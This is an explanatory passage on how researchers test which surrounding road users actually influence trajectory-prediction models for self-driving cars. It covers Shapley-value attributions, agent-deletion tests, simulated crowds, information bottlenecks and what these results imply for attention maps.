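The sum runs over car B's possible paths s_B. For example, if B yields with a probability of 0.3 in the ordinary forecast and 0.9 in the forecast conditioned on A cutting in, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79. The divergence is zero if conditioning on A's path doesn't change the forecast for B. Averaging it over A's likely paths gives the mutual information between the two futures, which Tolstaya and colleagues use as an interactivity score. Like TTC, this score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which car influences the other.

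Giving the model another car's future motion reduced the average error from 3.49 m to 3.14 m. Tolstaya and colleagues also compared their score with distance as a way to select which agents to keep when predicting the self-driving car's path. Selecting by score worked better when they kept up to four agents, and distance worked better beyond that.

The score also can't rule out a confounder. One of the high-scoring pairs is two cars in parallel lanes that both slow down because a traffic light changes.

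Conditioning can mislead even without a shared cause. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated a robot car and a human driver approaching the same point, each from 15 m away. The human drove at 8 m/s, while the robot accelerated hard from 5 m/s to 10 m/s. When Tang and colleagues conditioned on the robot's path, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they forced the robot to follow that path, the human sometimes didn't yield, and the cars could collide.

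The forecasts differ because the robot car's behaviour in the underlying data depended on the human driver's. A car that accelerates through a junction usually does so because the other driver is giving way, so its acceleration is evidence that the other driver yielded. If a planner forces the car to accelerate regardless, the acceleration is no longer evidence of yielding, and the other driver can react only to what the car has done so far.

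A step-by-step model avoids part of the problem. The tester fixes one car's path, and at each step the model predicts the other cars using only what has already happened. In *MotionLM*, this improved the main accuracy score by 3.7% over forecasts made without the fixed path, while revealing the whole path at once improved it by 8.2%. The higher score came largely from predictions that make no sense as reactions. For example, if a self-driving car is stopped behind another vehicle, a model given the self-driving car's future forward movement may predict that the vehicle in front will move too. A planner could then treat the occupied space as safe to drive into.

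Tang and colleagues use Shapley values to detect this kind of leak. They divided the robot's six-second future into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The last two parts should contribute nothing, since they come after the period being forecast. In Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, they accounted for 39% of the total improvement in average error. Blocking the model's access to the whole future reduced their contribution to almost zero.

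Even without such a leak, a forecast may not match what real drivers would do. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that conditioning a model on an action does not by itself show how the world would respond to an action that nobody took. A hidden common cause, such as the green light in the earlier example, can also distort a step-by-step forecast.

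## What the tests have found in driving models

The first broad test of this kind suggested that traffic models hardly use the agents around the target. Later tests found that models do react to surrounding agents, often irrelevant ones, and that retraining the same model changes which agents improve its predictions.

### Surrounding agents that add almost nothing

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to divide a prediction's accuracy among the target's own past and each surrounding agent. For most models they measured accuracy by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model gave the true path a high probability. They removed a surrounding agent by cutting its edge to the target, and removed the target's past by replacing it with a stationary track. They took the score of the most helpful surrounding agent in each scene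 and averaged these scores over all scenes. As a control, they added a dummy agent from another scene or time, which could not have affected the target.

The tests covered three published predictors and a stronger variant of one of them, Trajectron++. On nuScenes and two other common datasets, nearly all the accuracy came from the target's own past. The most helpful real agent scored close to zero, about the same as the dummy agent. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had a minADE of 0.49 m and the stronger variant 0.26 m, and removing the surrounding agents changed neither figure. The variant's improvement must therefore have come from something other than those agents, probably its deeper encoder for the target's past.

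On recordings of professional basketball games, by contrast, removing the other players and the ball raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36% and that of the stronger variant by 57%, and real players received much higher scores than dummies. The networks can therefore learn interactions when the training data contain enough of them.

An average over a whole dataset can hide rare interactions. If surrounding agents reduce the error by 0.5 m in 2% of scenes and don't affect it in the rest, the mean error falls by only 0.01 m. A score near zero also doesn't prove that an agent has no influence in the model, because an agent that changes the prediction without making it more accurate scores zero too. And it doesn't show that real drivers ignore each other, because, as Makansi and colleagues point out, a model may have failed to learn an influence that exists.

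### Deleting agents that people judged irrelevant

Roelofs and colleagues asked people which agents mattered and then compared their answers with models' behaviour. As described earlier, one vote out of five was enough to count an agent as causal. The researchers told labellers to include an agent if they were unsure, but the labellers still marked only 13% of agents. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars, and cars more likely than pedestrians, perhaps because many pedestrians were on the pavement.

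The test used six trained versions of three predictors: MultiPath++, Scene Transformer and Wayformer. Deleting every non-causal agent changed the error in a scene by 25% to 38% of the model's original average error. The average error rose much less, because improvements in some scenes cancelled most of the losses in others. For MultiPath++, it rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, while the average change per scene was 0.141 m. An analysis of average accuracy, like the one in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, would miss most of the change in individual scenes.

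| Deleted agents | Average change in error per scene, six models | Scenes in which MultiPath++ improved |
|---|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary agents | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

When equal numbers of agents were deleted, removing causal agents had nearly three times the effect of removing non-causal ones. Some of that difference may come from distance, since causal agents were on average much closer to the car. The models look hardly able to tell the two groups apart in the first two rows, but the second deletion is much larger because most scenes have far more non-causal agents.

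Surprisingly, deleting the agents a driver was reacting to improved the prediction in 42.7% of scenes. The averages for MultiPath++ imply that predictions improved by about 0.12 m on average in these scenes and got worse by about 0.18 m in the others. Most scenes barely changed, so a small number of large changes must account for much of both figures. Deleting non-causal agents can also improve predictions. In one scene, a non-causal agent was in front of the car, and Scene Transformer failed to predict that the car would drive forward. It predicted this correctly after all the non-causal agents were deleted.

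Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations for the sensitivity to irrelevant agents:

- **Overfitting.** A model may learn accidental patterns, such as a link between a driver's speed and the number of cars in a distant car park. When they trained MultiPath++ well past its best point, it began to slow down for no reason after the deletions.
- **Unfamiliar scenes.** Nearly empty roads may be rare in the training data.
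- **Reading the road from other agents.** All the models received a detailed map, but some predictions broke the road layout after the deletions. In one scene, a predicted right turn became far too wide, possibly because the stationary cars on the side street no longer showed where the road was.
- **Few candidate paths.** A model with six paths may use several of them for different speeds along one route, so a small change in the input can remove a whole manoeuvre from the set.

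The third explanation is based on a few individual scenes. Deleting all stationary agents barely changed the average error (minADE) of one version of Scene Transformer, from 0.250 m to 0.249 m, and reduced it in the other two. This doesn't refute the explanation, because minADE is calculated from only the best of the six paths, so an extra path that leaves the road would not affect it.

More training data helped, lowering MultiPath++'s relative change from 37% with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it. Randomly dropping non-causal agents during training lowered the change only from 38% to 37%.

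### Crowds in which the true effects are known

Rahimi and colleagues set out to avoid two weaknesses in human labels. The labellers did not have to follow chains of cause and effect, so the first car in a braking queue counts as non-causal. They also judged agents one at a time, while the test deletes all the agents labelled non-causal at once. A model that changes its prediction after such a deletion may be responding correctly.

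Rahimi and colleagues therefore used their simulated crowds. Rerunning a scene without pedestrian i shows how far the target's path moves, which is that pedestrian's true effect E_i under the simulation program's rules. They then deleted the same pedestrian from a trained predictor's input, measured how far its prediction moved (Ê_i), and averaged the difference over all K surrounding pedestrians:

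average causal error = (1/K) Σ_i |Ê_i − E_i|

Across six predictors, this error was 0.024 to 0.049 for pedestrians with almost no true effect, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct influences and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect ones. A closer look at one predictor, AutoBots, showed that it underestimated most effects, especially indirect ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the main fault is reacting too little to agents that matter, rather than too much to agents that don't.

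The comparison between the groups is less informative than it looks, because a pedestrian counted as non-causal only if the true effect was below 0.02. A predictor that ignored everyone would therefore have had an error below 0.02 for that group, and all six predictors did worse than that. The underestimates for causal pedestrians are stronger evidence, because the true effects in that group had no such upper limit.

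Accuracy was also a poor guide to which of the six predictors had learned the right influences. The most accurate, with an average path error of 0.237, had the largest causal errors for both direct and indirect influences. The predictor with the smallest causal errors had a path error of 0.307.

Researchers who know the true effects can also train a network on them. Rahimi and colleagues added a training task in which the network's internal description of a scene must change more when a pedestrian with a larger effect is removed. They trained AutoBots on this task in simulation and on ordinary prediction with real pedestrians. The resulting model had an average error of 0.516 m with a quarter of the real data, about the same as the 0.517 m for plain AutoBots with all of it.

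The simulated pedestrians differ greatly from traffic, and even from real pedestrians. When used to predict real crowds, the simulator had an average error of 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBots. The experiment can show that a network failed to learn the rules behind its training data, but the size of the failure may differ for cars.

### When one car cannot react

These tests all changed the input to a one-shot prediction. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested a closed-loop simulator, TrafficBots V1.5. They first let it control every agent, then forced the Waymo car to repeat its recorded path while the simulator controlled the rest. In one scene, the Waymo car stopped at a yellow light, and the simulated car behind it failed to react and hit it. When the simulator controlled both cars, the front car drove through the junction and there was no collision.

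The researchers compared the two runs using the Waymo challenge's realism score, which combines measures such as speed, distance to other agents and collisions. The simulator's score changed by an average of 0.025 for the challenge's usual set of agents, and by 0.042, or 68% more, for the agents that labellers had marked as causal, which are the ones that matter most to the car.

The labels fit this test only loosely, because they record which agents influenced the Waymo car, while the test concerns which agents respond to it. Schofield and colleagues argue that influence is usually mutual, which is reasonable for two cars at a junction but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking.

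### Helpful agents and confounding agents

Jost and colleagues returned to Shapley values to find which individual agents improve a prediction. They call agents that lower the NLL "Super Agents" and those that raise it "Confounding Agents". The table gives the minADE for QEANet and LAformer, two predictors tested on nuScenes, and for MTR on Waymo scenes with at most 24 agents. Errors are not comparable between the two datasets.

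| Predictor | All agents | Only helpful agents | No surrounding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 m | 0.961 m | 1.116 m |
| LAformer | 0.948 m | 0.882 m | 1.024 m |
| MTR | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |

For QEANet, the helpful agents reduce the error by 0.155 m, and adding the rest raises it again by 0.092 m. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, by contrast, surrounding agents on nuScenes seemed to contribute nothing. The results probably differ because the newer predictors use surrounding agents more. Cancelling between helpful and harmful agents can't explain the earlier result, because Makansi and colleagues scored only the most helpful agent in each scene.

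No one could reach the accuracy in the middle column in practice, because Jost and colleagues needed the true future path to decide which agents were helpful. Even if agents shifted the prediction in random directions, keeping only those that happened to shift it towards the true path would lower the error. The problem is also much smaller for some predictors and datasets than for others. On Waymo, the harmful agents increased MTR's error by only 0.005 m.

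A more troubling result is that retraining QEANet changed which agents were helpful. Jost and colleagues trained the model five times with different random seeds and counted how many of the five copies each agent was helpful to. If each result were an independent 50/50 chance, all five copies would agree on an agent about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵) and split three to two about 63% of the time. The actual counts closely followed this random baseline. When they ran a single copy five times with different sampling seeds, the results were consistent for most agents. The variation therefore comes from training, not from random sampling at test time.

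This comparison uses only the sign of each agent's contribution. An agent with almost no effect can be slightly helpful in one copy and slightly harmful in the next. If most agents are like that, the counts will look random even if the few large effects have the same sign in every copy. Weighting each agent by the size of its contribution would show how much of the disagreement comes from agents with large effects.

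### Influential agents that do not help

Two results for MTR in the same paper seem to conflict. Deleting causal agents changed its error by 61.7%, compared with 12.7% for non-causal agents, which suggests that MTR distinguishes between them well. But causal agents were helpful only slightly more often than chance, and non-causal agents were helpful about as often as chance.

The results are compatible because an agent can change a model's prediction without making it more accurate. Suppose a driver slows down for a cyclist and covers 30 m. Without the cyclist in the input, two copies of a model both predict 40 m. With the cyclist, the first predicts 32 m, while the second predicts far too much braking and a distance of only 16 m.

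Deleting the cyclist moves the first copy's prediction by 8 m and the second's by 24 m, so the cyclist has a strong influence in both. Including the cyclist reduces the error from 10 m to 2 m in the first copy but raises it from 10 m to 14 m in the second. The deletion test records only the size of these changes, 8 m and 4 m, while the count of helpful agents includes the cyclist in the first copy but not in the second.

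Deleting a causal agent also changes the right answer. Without the cyclist, the real driver might well have covered 40 m, so both predictions for the edited scene could be correct. The test still compares them with the recorded 30 m and reports an error of 10 m. Even a perfect model would therefore show a large change when causal agents are deleted, so the 61.7% does not measure how badly MTR behaves. The 12.7% comes closer, although some of it may be an appropriate response to indirect influence.

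The two measures also weight agents differently. A few causal agents with very large effects can account for most of the 61.7%, while the count weights every causal agent equally, however small its effect.

### What the information bottleneck did not fix

The compression module that Jost and colleagues add to filter out harmful agents is called a "conditional information bottleneck" and sits after the encoder for surrounding agents. Let X₁ be the features of the surrounding agents, X₂ those of the target, Y the target's future path and T the compressed version of X₁ that the rest of the network receives. In principle, training minimises

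−I(Y; T | X₂) + β I(X₁; T | X₂)

Here I(A; B | C) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing B reduces our uncertainty about A once we know C. The first term rewards information in T that helps predict the target beyond what the target's own past provides. The second penalises all the information T carries about the surrounding agents, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

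The bottleneck slightly reduced MTR's average error on Waymo, from 0.673 m to 0.664 m. On nuScenes, QEANet's error fell from 1.053 m to 1.042 m, but it fell by a similar amount with no surrounding agents in the input, so better filtering can't be the main reason. LAformer's error rose from 0.948 m to 0.985 m, though the model became much less sensitive to noise in the tracks.

MTR's change after non-causal agents were removed fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, and its change after causal agents were removed fell from 61.7% to 58.1%. Both reductions are small, and together they look more like a weaker reaction to all agents than better selection of the causal ones.

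The agents that helped still differed between retrained copies, and causal agents helped no more often than before. But the agents that helped all five copies lowered the NLL by about 3 on average, instead of 0.5.

The training objective may partly explain why the main problem remained. It rewards information about another agent that helps predict the target's path, whether or not that agent affects the target. In the earlier example of two cars at a red light, car A's start predicts car B's, so even a perfect bottleneck would keep the information about car A unless the input included the state of the light. When two cars ahead of the target move almost identically, as in another earlier example, different training runs can still select different cars.

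### Two tests from the summer of 2026

Panda and colleagues, who got such unstable rankings by removing objects from camera images, also looked for the effects of each removal inside Alpamayo 1. The model has an image encoder, a language model and a module that generates the path. They measured how much each removal changed the language model's final vector, because this is where the path module receives the language model's result. They then classed each removal's change in this vector, and its change in prediction error, as small or large by splitting each measure at its median.

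The two matching combinations, in which the internal change and the effect on the error were both large or both small, each contained about 33% of the removals. The other two contained about 17% each. All four would have contained 25% if the internal change and the effect on the error were unrelated. The internal change therefore partly predicts the effect on the error, but about one removal in six changed the vector little and still had a larger than median effect. Panda and colleagues suggest both that information reaches the path module by another route and that this module greatly amplifies tiny differences. Either would be a problem for an explanation read from a single point in the network.

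In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the Waymo labels for a harder version of the deletion test. They trained four predictors on ordinary scenes, then tested them on the held-back 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, after deleting those agents. The minADE was higher than on ordinary scenes by 23% for Wayformer, 24% for MTR, 30% for AutoBots and 35% for Scene Transformer.

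Some of this increase has nothing to do with the deletion. A simple predictor that receives only the car's own past, and so cannot be affected by deleting other agents, also did 6% worse on the held-back scenes. Those scenes must be harder. Since that predictor already had a much higher error, subtracting its 6% from the other figures would give only a rough estimate of the deletion's effect. Running the four predictors on the same crowded scenes with every agent present would separate the two causes properly. Navarro and colleagues also trained each predictor only once per experiment, so differences between training runs could account for some of the ranking.

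### Consequences for attention maps

None of these studies checked whether attention weights predict the effects it measured. Makansi and colleagues cut edges, Schofield and colleagues fixed one car's path, and the others removed agents or objects. Panda and colleagues extracted attention weights for the removed objects but published no results from them. Ahmadi and colleagues compared the human labels with CRiTIC's edge scores, not its attention weights. *Attention Is Not Relevance* and Hazard and colleagues' work on LaneGCN, both described earlier, made the direct comparisons for driving models, though the LaneGCN work tested a related score.

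The removal tests still limit what an attention map can show. If two trained copies of a model depend on different agents, the same map cannot be faithful to both. A company that retrains its predictor every month therefore cannot assume that last month's map describes the new copy.

How often this happens is unknown, because the disagreement Jost and colleagues found is about which agents help. In the cyclist example, both copies react strongly to the cyclist, but the cyclist helps only one of them. Both attention maps could have a thick arrow from the cyclist, and both would correctly show its influence in the model.

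To settle the question, researchers would need to train several copies of one model, then produce an attention map and run a removal test for each. Arrows that appear in every copy and match a large displacement in each removal test would be evidence about the model's design and training data. Arrows that pass the test in only one copy would still be useful to an engineer trying to explain that copy's mistakes.
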